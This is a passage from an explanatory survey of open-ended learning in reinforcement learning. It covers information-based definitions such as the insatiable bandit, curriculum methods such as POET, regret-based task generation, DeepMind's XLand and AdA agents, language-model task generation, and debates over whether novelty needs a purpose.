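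B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the hidden facts and the action, which measures how strongly the action depends on the facts. Zhu and Van Roy measure it in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that presses at random gets an average reward of 0.5, so a reward of 0.5 has a bit-equivalent of zero. To average 1, the agent has to know which button is good, which takes 0.69 nats of information. To average 0.75, it only has to be right three times out of four, which takes 0.13 nats.

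Zhu and Van Roy find the bit-equivalent of each round's expected reward and average these values over the T rounds so far. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. The two-button environment is not open-ended because the average can never exceed 0.69.

### Why most bandits are not open-ended

The same limit applies to any fixed, finite set of actions. Identifying one action out of n takes at most ln n nats, so with 18 buttons the bit-equivalent never exceeds 2.89 nats, even if the agent learns an unlimited amount. For example, if each button gives a fixed reward with no noise, a single press reveals a number with infinitely many digits, which is formally infinite information, but the agent needs only enough of it to choose a button. The limit applies to a single choice, and a long sequence of presses can use far more information.

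An infinite set of actions removes this limit, but the agent may then be unable to gather information fast enough. In a linear bandit, each action is a list of d numbers, and the reward is their sum, weighted by d unknown weights, plus noise. The agent cannot use more information about the weights than it has collected, and each new noisy measurement of the same weights adds less than the last. With one weight, and with the weight and noise each having variance 1, T measurements give ½ ln(1 + T) nats. That is 2.3 nats after 100 rounds and 4.6 after 10,000, so a hundred times as much data doubles the information. With d weights, the total grows at most in proportion to d ln T.

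Gaussian-process bandits replace the weights with an unknown function, such as how well a fern grows for each amount of water. The function can be written as a sum of infinitely many patterns, from broad trends to fine detail, so there is always more to learn. Under the standard assumptions, however, the patterns' variances add up to a finite total. All but the first few patterns therefore vary so little that noise mostly hides them, and the information gained per round falls towards zero.

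Infinitely many buttons with unrelated payoffs fail for another reason. After T rounds, the agent has tried at most T buttons, and identifying the best of them takes at most ln T nats of information. That is 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds and 13.8 after a million, so the information needed grows far more slowly than T. Trying one button reveals nothing about the others, and Zhu and Van Roy suspect that this independence alone rules out open-endedness.

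Unlimited rewards don't make constant exploration optimal either. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a teacher who pays a student for reciting the digits of π and charges for mistakes, with larger sums for longer attempts. In the formal version, the student must discover a hidden sequence of whole numbers. With one choice of settings, the student earns 2ᵏ for reciting the first k numbers correctly and loses 2ᵏ⁻¹ for a wrong attempt of that length. A student who knows three numbers can earn 8 every round by reciting them, or guess a fourth, with a one-in-four chance of earning 16 and a three-in-four chance of losing 8. Arumugam and colleagues proved that an optimal agent neither explores in every round nor stops exploring for good. They conjecture that with these settings the best agent eventually explores in about half of all rounds.

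The best student in this game never stops learning, but the game is not open-ended under Zhu and Van Roy's definition. The bit-equivalent depends on average reward, and a rare, large reward can raise the average while using very little information. For example, a student who knows the first 20 numbers could recite them only once in 131,072 rounds and recite nothing the rest of the time. Reciting the numbers earns 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 and reciting nothing earns 1, so the student averages about 9 per round. The student's choices hardly ever depend on the hidden numbers, so they use only about 0.0003 nats. Reciting longer sequences even more rarely brings this figure arbitrarily close to zero. Every reward level in the game therefore has a bit-equivalent of zero, which seems the wrong result for a game that always rewards further learning.

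### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy found a bandit that meets their definition, and they call it insatiable. The agent has an infinite row of switches and can turn on any finite number of them in each round. Each switch that is on adds a fixed hidden amount to the reward, and the agent sees only the total plus noise. The hidden amounts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, so turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward by 1 on average, and only about 16% of switches increase it.

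If an agent knew which switches were good, it could turn on only those. Knowing whether a switch is good takes about 0.44 nats of information and adds about 0.083 to the expected reward. An expected reward of 1 therefore takes 12 switches and about 5.2 nats, and the information needed grows in proportion to the expected reward.

This policy gives only an upper bound on the bit-equivalent, because another policy might earn the same reward with less information. For example, an agent that turns on only the switches worth more than 1 gains about 0.031 per switch considered and uses about 0.11 nats, or 3.5 nats per unit of reward. It has to consider more switches, but there are plenty of them. Zhu and Van Roy prove a lower bound of 2 nats per unit. The true bit-equivalent lies between the two bounds, so it must grow in proportion to the reward, however valuable any single switch is.

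The agent still has to find the good switches, and Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails badly at this. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one possible version of the hidden facts from its current beliefs and takes the best action for that version. An untested switch looks good in about 16% of these draws. With infinitely many untested switches, the agent would try to turn on infinitely many at once, which the rules forbid. Restricting the agent to a finite set of switches does not solve the problem if the set is large. With 1,000 untested switches, it turns on about 159 and loses about 159 in that round. Restricting it permanently to a small set limits what it can achieve, since 100 switches can never use more than 69 nats.

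Zhu and Van Roy raise the number of switches gradually. Their agent works in periods that double in length, and in each period it applies Thompson sampling to only the first m switches, where m is a small fixed fraction of the period's length. This gives it time to learn these switches before the next period adds more. Its reward per round then grows in proportion to time, and so does the average bit-equivalent, because each unit of reward needs at least 2 nats. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can exceed this linear rate. The guarantee is weak in practice, because the conditions in the proof allow only about one switch for every 18,000 rounds.

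A small experiment by Arumugam and colleagues supports the idea of widening the target step by step. They limited the π game to the first two digits, which leaves 100 possible answers. Ordinary Thompson sampling treated each pair of digits as a separate possibility and needed up to 90 rounds, while an agent that aimed at the first digit and then the second needed at most 20.

A bandit can be open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. Zhu and Van Roy also analyse a version in which a curve maps the total to a reward between 0 and 1. An agent needs at least 7.8 nats to earn 0.99 and at least 12.4 to earn 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the shortfall from 1 adds 4.6 nats to this minimum, so the information can grow forever while the reward barely changes. An owner would hardly notice the difference between a robot that waters the plants correctly 999 times in 1,000 and one that does so 9,999 times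 in 10,000. The definition therefore ensures that the information is useful, but not that it makes a noticeable difference.

### Limits of the theory

All of these results concern decisions that take one step. The theory doesn't cover watering a fern, which takes many steps, because what the robot does at one step changes what it can do next. It also doesn't cover a world that changes over time, although Abel and colleagues and Behdin and colleagues care most about that setting. Zhu and Van Roy name both as the next things to cover. Their successful agent also needs someone to decide in advance how fast to add switches. The designer of a household robot would have to know which skills to make available and when, which is hard for chores that nobody foresaw.

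The definition depends on what the designer believes at the start, even though it has no observer. If the designer already knew the value of every switch, the agent would have nothing to find out, and every bit-equivalent would be zero. The same bandit can therefore be open-ended for one designer and not for another. These beliefs are explicit because they are part of the mathematical problem, but nobody knows how to write them down for a real home.

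Nobody has yet measured a large trained agent this way either. The measurement requires the set of possible environments, their probabilities, and the least information any agent could use to achieve a given reward, and these are available only in simple models.

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that does not assume an agent can ever return to an earlier situation. For each situation the agent has met, they compare its reward from then on with what it would have earned by following some other policy. If the average shortfall shrinks to zero for every fixed policy in a chosen set, the agent is adapting well. The test can handle a changing home, but it does not require an agent's knowledge to grow. It also cannot rank two agents, because they will have met different situations.

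Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, tested a related measure, interactivity, on neural networks. Interactivity is how much continued learning reduces an agent's errors in predicting its own future experience, compared with stopping learning. An agent scores well by seeking out experiences that it can learn to predict but could not have predicted without learning. This resembles the two conditions of Hughes and colleagues, with the agent as its own observer. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep their scores up, while deep linear networks, which can represent only much simpler relationships, kept higher scores as they grew larger. The problem was synthetic and the agents pursued interactivity for its own sake, so the experiment tested their ability to keep learning but not whether what they learned would help with any other task.

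## The view that a vast task space with a fixed interface is enough

Some researchers expect an agent to cope with new tasks if it has trained on enough different ones. They fix its interface, the raw inputs and outputs through which it interacts with its environment, and write a program that generates harder and more varied tasks as the agent improves. Nobody has to design a state space for each task, as Thrun did for Xavier, and the agent does not have to build one, as Doncieux and colleagues require. A household robot, for example, would practise chores such as finding a sock or clearing a table in millions of simulated flats, always receiving camera images and sending motor commands. If its owner later asked it to water the fern, the task should be a variation on things it could already do.

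Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, wanted a task space that is vast, diverse and smooth. In a smooth space, a small change to a task only slightly changes properties such as its difficulty, so there is usually a next task within the agent's reach. They call the resulting learning potentially open-ended, but limited by what the task space can express and what the agent's neural network can learn.

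### POET

An earlier system, POET, invents obstacle courses while training simulated walkers to cross them (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*). Each walker is a two-dimensional figure with two legs and a motor at each hip and knee. A small neural network receives 24 numbers, including ten distance readings and the joint angles, and returns four motor commands. The walker earns reward for moving forward, loses a little for effort and for tilting, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

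POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one course and one network that is learning to cross it. It begins with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three steps:

1. At intervals, it copies courses on which the paired walker already scores 200 or more, and randomly changes settings such as the width of the gaps, the height of the stumps and the roughness of the ground. It tries a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300. This is a minimal criterion like the one Soros and Stanley proposed for reproduction, and it excludes courses that are hopeless or trivial. POET gives priority to the courses least like those it has already produced. When the list is full, the oldest pair leaves.
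2. It trains each network on its own course.
3. At intervals, it tries the other networks on each course, both as they are and after one step of training there. If one of them does better than the course's current network, a copy of it takes over the course.

For the training step, POET uses a method called evolution strategies. It makes 512 copies of a network, adds a different random change ε to the weights of each copy, and runs them all on the course. If E₁ to E₅₁₂ are their scores, it moves the original weights in the direction

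E₁ε₁ + E₂ε₂ + … + E₅₁₂ε₅₁₂

so changes that led to high scores count for more.

In runs without any copying of networks between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class. One run with copying shows how it helped. The walker on flat ground first learned to shuffle along without standing up. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET copied the upright walker back to the flat ground to replace the shuffler. The upright walker eventually scored 349 there. When Wang and colleagues trained the shuffler on flat ground alone for 3,000 iterations, it reached 309 and never stood up. In each of three full runs, POET tried about 19,000 times to replace a network, and about half of the attempts succeeded.

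### Could the walkers have learned the same courses directly?

Wang and colleagues ran evolution strategies from scratch on several courses that POET had invented and solved, five times per course for up to 16,000 steps. On three courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as solving a course. The walkers had learned to go forward and then stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

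They also tried a gradual curriculum, which started from flat ground and raised the settings step by step towards the target course, using as many training steps as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. Agents trained this way often solved the easiest class of target courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

The optimiser was the same throughout, so these results are good evidence that the route matters. The comparison still favours POET, because the targets were all courses it had solved and the budget excluded its training on courses that did not contribute to those solutions. A full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance, which is what the owner of a household robot would usually want.

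### Enhanced POET

The original POET could combine only a few kinds of obstacle, and it used the settings for those obstacles to measure how new a course was. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the obstacles and the measure. It generates the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns a height. Mutations can add neurons and connections to this network, so in theory it can produce any landscape.

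Without a list of settings to compare, POET needed a new measure of difference. The researchers' solution was to compare how courses rank the walkers. Every walker, including retired ones, attempts the course. POET limits very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, ranks the walkers, and converts the ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose there are three walkers, and walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over stumps:

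| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| High stumps | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The distance between flat ground and high stumps is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. The distance between flat ground and the gentle slope is zero, even if they look different.

This measure works in any domain where agents receive scores. On the old obstacle courses, it produced the same variety as the hand-made measure but took 82% more computation. A stricter rule for copying walkers between courses, tested separately, cut computation by about 20%. One weakness is that a course that is harder for every walker doesn't count as new if the walkers' ranking stays the same.

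To measure progress, Wang and colleagues counted the courses that were neither too hard nor too easy for any walker produced so far, and that POET later solved. Over five runs, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, when its obstacles could provide few new challenges. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000 iterations, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. As with the robot arranging coloured cubes, a count that is still rising does not show that the process has no limit. Wang and colleagues expect the count to level off eventually, because an obstacle course can pose only so many problems that a walker is physically able to solve.

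The count also depends on which skills each walker has. The walkers tend to specialise, so a course that combines steep slopes and wide gaps can count as new when no single walker handles both. An agent that had kept all the skills might cross it immediately. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) make the related criticism that POET offers no clear way to apply what its population has learned to an unseen task.

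### Choosing tasks by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 were set by hand for one walking task. Unsupervised environment design, a framework that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a more general quantity called regret, which is the best achievable score on a task minus the agent's own score. The generator looks for tasks with high regret, and the agent trains to reduce it.

Suppose the household robot has four practice rooms, with scores out of 100:

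| Room | Best achievable score | Robot's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Chairs in the way | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Closed door | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Locked door and no key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that looked for the robot's lowest score would choose the locked door, where there is nothing to learn. If it looks for the highest regret instead, it chooses the closed door. Once practice raises the robot's score there to 65, regret falls to 15, and the room with the chairs becomes the best choice.

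In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and rewards the generator for tasks on which the second agent beats the first. If the second robot scores 75 at the closed door, the estimated regret is 65, close to the true value. If it also scores 10, the estimate is zero, and the generator skips the most useful room.

Another method, prioritised level replay, draws tasks at random instead of designing them. It estimates the regret on each task from signals such as errors in the agent's own predictions, and keeps the highest-scoring tasks in an archive for repeated practice. Pantè and colleagues note that such estimates can favour tasks that are too hard. For tasks that end in success or failure, Alexander Rutherford and colleagues proposed using the success rate multiplied by the failure rate as the score. This score is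 zero for tasks the agent always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for tasks it solves half the time.

Even true regret can mislead, because an agent cannot always eliminate it. The ROTATE paper, which presents a method for training cooperative agents, gives an example in which two players must pick different objects at the same moment. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so any policy does badly with at least one of them. Environments can have the same problem. Suppose two flats look identical, but the watering can is in the left cupboard of one and the right cupboard of the other, and the robot has time to open only one door. If it opens the left door with probability q, it fails in the first flat with probability 1 − q and in the second with probability q, and one of these is always at least 0.5. A generator that follows regret could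 therefore keep sending the robot to these flats forever, although the robot has nothing more to learn there.

When other agents are present, regret depends on them too. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that keeps a separate archive of high-regret environments for each opponent, because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest environment on average may not form the hardest combination.

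### XLand

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind used a huge task space to train a single agent with general abilities, whereas POET had produced many specialists. Each task in XLand, their simulated 3D world, combines a landscape containing movable objects, a game, and one or two other players. The agent has the same controls in every task. It sees a first-person image, some information about any object it is holding, and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own reward.

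A goal combines simple relations (near, on, seeing, holding and their opposites) using "and" and "or". For example, an agent might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see an opponent. In hide and seek, one player has to see the other, who has to avoid being seen. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal holds. With about 200 relations and up to three alternatives of three relations each, there are more than 10¹⁸ goals, and more than 10³⁷ games for two players.

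At any moment, most of these tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. A filter therefore runs the agent and a policy that acts at random ten times each on every proposed task. It accepts the task for training if three conditions hold:

- The agent rarely gets a high score.
- The agent usually does clearly better than the random policy.
- The random policy does badly.

The thresholds that define a suitable task change during training. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced a weaker agent and its thresholds with slightly altered copies of a stronger one. In one experiment, turning off the filter lowered the agent's tenth-percentile score, which it exceeds on 90% of tasks, by about 65%.

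Training ran through five generations. Each generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one (distillation), and that earlier agent then joined the pool of other players. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, undoing it, and reaching it again, which taught them to interact with the world. Ordinary reward discouraged interaction because an agent already earning reward risks losing it by touching anything.

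On held-out tasks from the generator, the final agent earned some reward in 95% of cases. The rest turned out to be impossible, such as making an opponent pick something up. Earning some reward is a low bar, though, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The median score was 112% of a reference level set by other trained agents, so the agent beat them, but the score does not measure how close it came to perfect play.

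Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and king of the hill, and kept them out of training. The agent averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of the best possible result, since no policy can score more than 900. In one task, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze it in place with a gadget and walked up it. The researchers say the throwing may have been a search for a ramp or a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works.

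The failures show more clearly what the agent had learned. When a chasm lay between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place it could not escape. It also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row, and when it had to lead another player, who was following it, onto a particular floor. That last task required experimenting with the other player's behaviour, which the agent did not do.

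### AdA

The XLand agent had only one attempt at each task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind trained AdA, an agent that improves over several attempts at a task. They added rules such as "if a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears", and hid some or all of the rules from the agent. The controls stay the same, but the world responds differently from task to task, so the agent has to experiment. The new version of XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

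AdA gets several trials at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so it can use what it found out earlier. Its weights change only during training. The researchers used prioritised level replay to choose training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. They estimated regret from the last trial alone, to select tasks that remain difficult after the agent has had a chance to experiment. The main single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps.

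On over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the generator, AdA scored higher when it had more trials. Bauer and colleagues then compared it with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved over the trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the people did, particularly in the first few trials. AdA failed some tasks that people could solve, such as one where the player needs to use one object to move another, a kind of action that is extremely rare in XLand. People failed some other tasks, probably because the controls were demanding.

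This comparison supports the claim that AdA adapts about as quickly as people do in this world. It is weaker evidence about which of them plays better, because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA also had more than a century's worth of practice with these objects and controls.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the scale of the system:

| What they varied | Range | Effect |
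|---|---|---|
| Size of the main network | 6 to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially on the hardest tasks and after several trials |
| Size of the task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, and a bigger gain for the larger network |
| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially after several trials |
| Longest training episode | 6 or 24 trials | Improvement continued for over 30 minutes with 24 trials, but stopped after 13 trials with 6 |

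The second row suggests that large networks overfit a small pool of tasks, so the pool and the network have to grow together. The variety of tasks also matters, since in another test a larger network helped less when the tasks were less complex. Each of these results comes from a single training run, although the researchers saw little difference between runs when they checked. The largest network did worse than one a tenth of its size unless it began by imitating a smaller teacher.

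AdA loses its memory at the end of each episode, so it gains lasting abilities only through training.

### Kinetix and tasks from language models

Kinetix, which Michael Matthews and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same approach to two-dimensional physics puzzles. A program generates tens of millions of scenes out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal in every scene is to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent controls whatever motors and thrusters are present, so its body can be a walking robot in one scene and a catapult in the next. Matthews and colleagues selected training scenes using Rutherford's product of success and failure rates. Their agent solved some human-designed scenes that it had never seen, without further training.

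Other researchers have used language models to choose tasks or to write them. Pantè and colleagues argue that scores alone don't show how close an agent is to succeeding. They trained teams of agents on battles in the video game StarCraft and gave recordings of the battles to a model that takes video and text as input, which recommended the next battle to train on. In one case, the team had never won, so its win rate gave no sign that it was close to succeeding, but the recording showed it gaining a clear advantage in numbers before losing to a single enemy. The model kept the team on the same battle, and the team's win rate rose to about 80%.

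Overall, this curriculum worked better than choosing tasks by numerical scores or giving the same model only text. The recommendations took about 1% of the training time. The model chose from an existing list of battles, though, so it made better use of the task space without adding to it.

OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues published in 2025, does extend the task space. A language model proposes tasks that the agent can probably learn and that a person would find interesting, and writes each one as a program. The household robot's training could then include dusting a bookshelf or rinsing a cup, even if nobody had put shelves or cups into the generator. LLM-POET, from 2024, similarly combines a language model with POET. These methods draw on the model's knowledge of what people do, which is much broader than a designer's list of settings and includes many household chores.

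### When the generator runs out of new kinds of task

The main objection to this view is that an agent can learn only a limited amount from a generator with fixed building blocks. The original POET stopped producing new challenges after 20,000 iterations. Hughes and colleagues noted that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

AdA probably ran short of new kinds of task, although it still had plenty of unused tasks. Its shortest trials last 75 steps, so 100 billion steps contain at most 1.3 billion trials. Even if every trial had used a different task, AdA would have trained on only about 5% of the 25 billion tasks in its pool. But many different tasks need the same skill. Changing a yellow sphere to a purple one creates such a task, and moving a wall a little often does too. The number of tasks in a task space is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent can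 learn in it.

One reply is to enrich the task generator. Enhanced POET got past the original POET's plateau by changing how it generated terrain, and AdA's hidden rules required agents to experiment in a world that had previously rewarded navigation and handling objects. Both changes worked, but researchers had to make them. If progress resumes each time researchers add a new kind of task, some of the open-endedness comes from the researchers. Bauer and colleagues suggest that multi-agent settings may help, because other learners keep changing the problem without a designer. XLand and ROTATE already use other learners this way to some extent, but those learners still act through the same controls in the same world.

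Another reply is to write the tasks in code, as OMNI-EPIC does. Code can describe far more tasks than a list of obstacle settings can, and a language model can keep writing new ones. Each new task then needs a way to check whether the agent has succeeded. OMNI-EPIC tested video models for this and found them too unreliable, though such models have improved since.

The method also needs a simulator that lets a program build new environments, and Pantè and colleagues point out that many simulators do not. Code can rearrange what the simulator models but cannot easily add what it leaves out. For example, if the simulator represents water as a coloured block that moves from can to pot, the robot will not learn that overwatering can harm a fern, however many watering tasks a language model writes.

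## Does novelty count if it serves no purpose?

A language model can write new tasks for a robot indefinitely, and many of them may be pointless. Suppose the household robot lines up its owner's twelve cups in a new order every night. Twelve cups have 479,001,600 possible orders, so the robot could continue for 1.3 million years without repeating one, but nobody would benefit. Researchers disagree about whether this is open-ended learning.

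Doncieux and colleagues would not count novelty that serves no purpose, because they require behaviour to be adapted as well as novel. They call this combination creativity, and suggest that open-ended learning could also mean continually producing creative behaviours. Their earlier framework defined every task by the reward it gives, so every task had a purpose.

Sigaud and colleagues leave purpose out of their definition to isolate a single property, although their intuition is that an agent should also do as well as possible on the goals it has already met.

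Hughes and colleagues require learnability instead of purpose, so the cups would count only if earlier arrangements helped an observer predict later ones. Zhu and Van Roy use the bit-equivalent, which depends on reward. The cups bring no reward, so they would add nothing to it.

### Five systems under four definitions

The table applies each definition to the same five systems. A bandit is an environment and produces nothing by itself, so the first three columns assume that an agent is playing it and learning well.

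| System | Novel and adapted | New to an observer | Novel and learnable | Ever more useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter (1, 2, 3, …) | No, unless counting is the goal | Yes | Depends on how the observer predicts | Does not apply |
| Random walk | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Agent cycling through ten policies | No | No | No | No |
| Finite-armed bandit | No | No, if the items are actions | No, once the agent settles on an action | No |
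| Insatiable bandit | Yes, if reward is the goal | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The last column does not apply to the counter or the random walk because neither involves actions or rewards. This limitation matters because a robot left alone for two weeks may have no rewards either.

A counter meets the requirement of adaptation if someone makes reaching the next number a goal. How strict the requirement is therefore depends on who sets the goals, and an autotelic agent sets its own, so it could make the requirement easy to meet.

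The agent that cycles through ten policies meets none of the criteria. An observer who remembers all ten sees nothing new, and one who has learned the cycle can predict every later policy. Choosing among ten policies also takes at most ln 10, or about 2.3, nats of information, however long the agent runs.

The finite-armed bandit's entry in the second column depends on whether the items are button presses or policies. If they are policies, and the agent presses the best button with probability 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, an observer who notices such small differences will find each policy new.

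The "probably" in the bottom row is based on an informal argument. If the loss is the number of switches whose setting the observer predicts wrongly, it should be higher for rounds further ahead, when the agent will have added more switches, and lower after the observer has watched for longer.

The definitions therefore disagree mainly about the counter and the random walk, which are the two systems that pursue nothing.

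### The random walk

The counter that moved up or down on a coin toss is a random walk, and the general calculation shows why it met both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions. Suppose that every night the robot moves a vase one centimetre left or right along a very long shelf, depending on a coin toss. Each step has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let X_t be the vase's position after t nights.

An observer who has watched for t nights can do no better than predict that the vase will stay where it is, because the later steps average out to zero. The error on night T is the sum of the T − t steps in between. These are independent, so their variances add up:

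E[(X_T − X_t)²] = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = T − t

An observer on night t predicts night T with an error of T − t. The error is one larger for night T + 1, so later nights are always less predictable. If the observer waits until night t′, the error for night T falls to T − t′, so a longer history always helps. Both conditions hold for every t and T, so the vase counts as open-ended.

The vase's movement achieves nothing, and the observer never gets better at predicting it. The observer keeps finding out where the vase is but learns nothing more about how it moves, so the expected squared error of a forecast ten nights ahead is 10 on the first night and still 10 after a thousand nights of watching.

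The vase also reaches positions it has never been in, so it meets the criterion in the second column of the table. New positions become rarer over time. The vase reaches about 16 different positions in the first 100 nights and about 160 in the first 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues also give a definition based on compression, which they conjecture is equivalent under suitable conditions. Later items must take more and more bits to record, and any given item must take fewer bits once the observer has a longer history. The vase also meets this definition. With an ideal code, its position takes about 2.7 bits on average to record ten nights ahead and about 3.2 bits twenty nights ahead.

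Subtracting the error that comes from pure chance would exclude the vase, but not every pointless system. Suppose a child once wrote out an endless random list of "left" and "right", and every night the robot adds a cup to a row with its handle pointing in the next direction on the list. An observer who has seen t cups and guesses the rest will get half of them wrong on average, so the expected number of mistakes about the row on night T is (T − t)/2. This grows with T and shrinks with t, as before. Because the list is already fixed, none of the error comes from chance in the system, and the correction removes nothing.

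Even a system with an obvious purpose can be novel and learnable and still have weaknesses, because it may not have explored everything that matters. Hughes and colleagues mention that other researchers found strategies, simple enough for amateurs to learn, that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo.

### Stepping stones

The best argument for tolerating useless behaviour is that nobody can tell in advance which behaviour will turn out to be useful. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made this case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. As Hughes and colleagues summarise it, the steps towards a solution may look nothing like the solution. In that case, a search that scores every step by its closeness to the goal will throw away the steps it needs.

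*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of a search for creatures that walk as fast as possible. The search would discard a precursor to wings because it would not make anything walk faster. Our robot might similarly develop a habit of picking things up just to feel how heavy they are. A designer who wanted a tidy flat would train the habit away as wasted effort. But when the owner asks for the plants to be watered, the robot could use the habit to tell a full watering can from an empty one.

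Experimental evidence supports this view. Stanley and colleagues report that novelty search, starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, produced significantly better walkers on average than a search for the best walker. Together with the maze results, this shows that a search can find good solutions without rewarding them.

Both experiments took place in small worlds, though, where a search soon runs out of behaviors that are new but useless. Stanley and colleagues concede that there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Once a search has found those, it can generate jittery movements almost forever, which the researchers do not consider interesting. They expect novelty search and quality-diversity search to stop producing anything interesting within days, because the problems stay the same.

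Examples of stepping stones are also biased by hindsight, because people remember the odd habit that led to something and don't record the many more that led nowhere. A robot has far less time for such failures than evolution had.

An owner might prefer a robot that had stopped producing anything new. Sigaud and colleagues note that if the environment does not change and the supply of new goals is limited, an agent could eventually learn enough to achieve any goal on the first attempt. Such an agent would be extremely useful even though it would not be open-ended.

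Nobody in this debate wants noise. Stanley and Lehman argued for searching for what is both novel and interesting, and Sigaud and colleagues left purpose out of their definition without recommending pointless agents. The practical disagreement is over which novelties to discard, and how early. A robot that discards whatever is useless today may lose behaviors that would have led to useful ones later, but if it keeps everything, it will accumulate random movements.

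One compromise is to require new forms to meet a minimal criterion. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes alongside neural networks that had to solve them. A maze or a network could reproduce if it met a minimal standard set by the other population, so what counted as useful in each population depended on the other. The mazes became more complex, and the networks evolved to solve them. Stanley and colleagues speculate that a billion years of this might produce mazes the size of the solar system, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether such mazes would satisfy the field's ambitions.

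### Rewarding learning progress

Another compromise is to reward an agent for improving its predictions. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that something is interesting to an observer when it improves the observer's predictive model. A robot with this motivation would soon lose interest in the vase, because once it learned that a coin decides each step, watching longer would not improve its predictions.

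In *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, Ren (2026) tested the idea on generated images. A generator produces an image, and a second network, the appraiser, reconstructs it. The appraiser then trains on that image for a few steps and reconstructs it again. The generator's reward is based on how much the appraiser's error falls, L₀ − L_T, where L₀ is the error before training and L_T is the error afterwards. The appraiser returns to its original settings before each new image, so its training on earlier images doesn't carry over.

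The raw improvement turned out to be a poor reward, because it favoured noise. Some invented figures show why:

| Image | Error before | Error after | Improvement | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar digit | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 80% |
| Letter in an unknown script | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 70% |
| Pure noise | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |

The noise shows the largest improvement because it starts with the most error, although the appraiser still cannot reconstruct it. If improvement is measured as the share of error removed, the familiar digit scores highest instead, and Ren found the same reversal in the real data. Ren therefore multiplied the improvement by two factors, one that is largest when the initial error is near a chosen target and one that is largest when the final error is low. Together they favour images like the unknown letter.

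With these corrections, an appraiser trained on handwritten digits gave Korean and Greek characters higher rewards than digits blended with noise, even when both started with the same error. Pure noise earned almost no reward. The generator produced coherent, stroke-like shapes that resembled an unfamiliar script. When Ren instead pushed the generator away from known digits without rewarding improvement, the images became unfamiliar, but the appraiser could not learn them.

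Ren also reports that, among images with similar initial errors, the final reward had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the improvement and −0.10 with the factor for initial error. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the final reward is calculated from the improvement. The comparison between scripts and noisy digits is more convincing.

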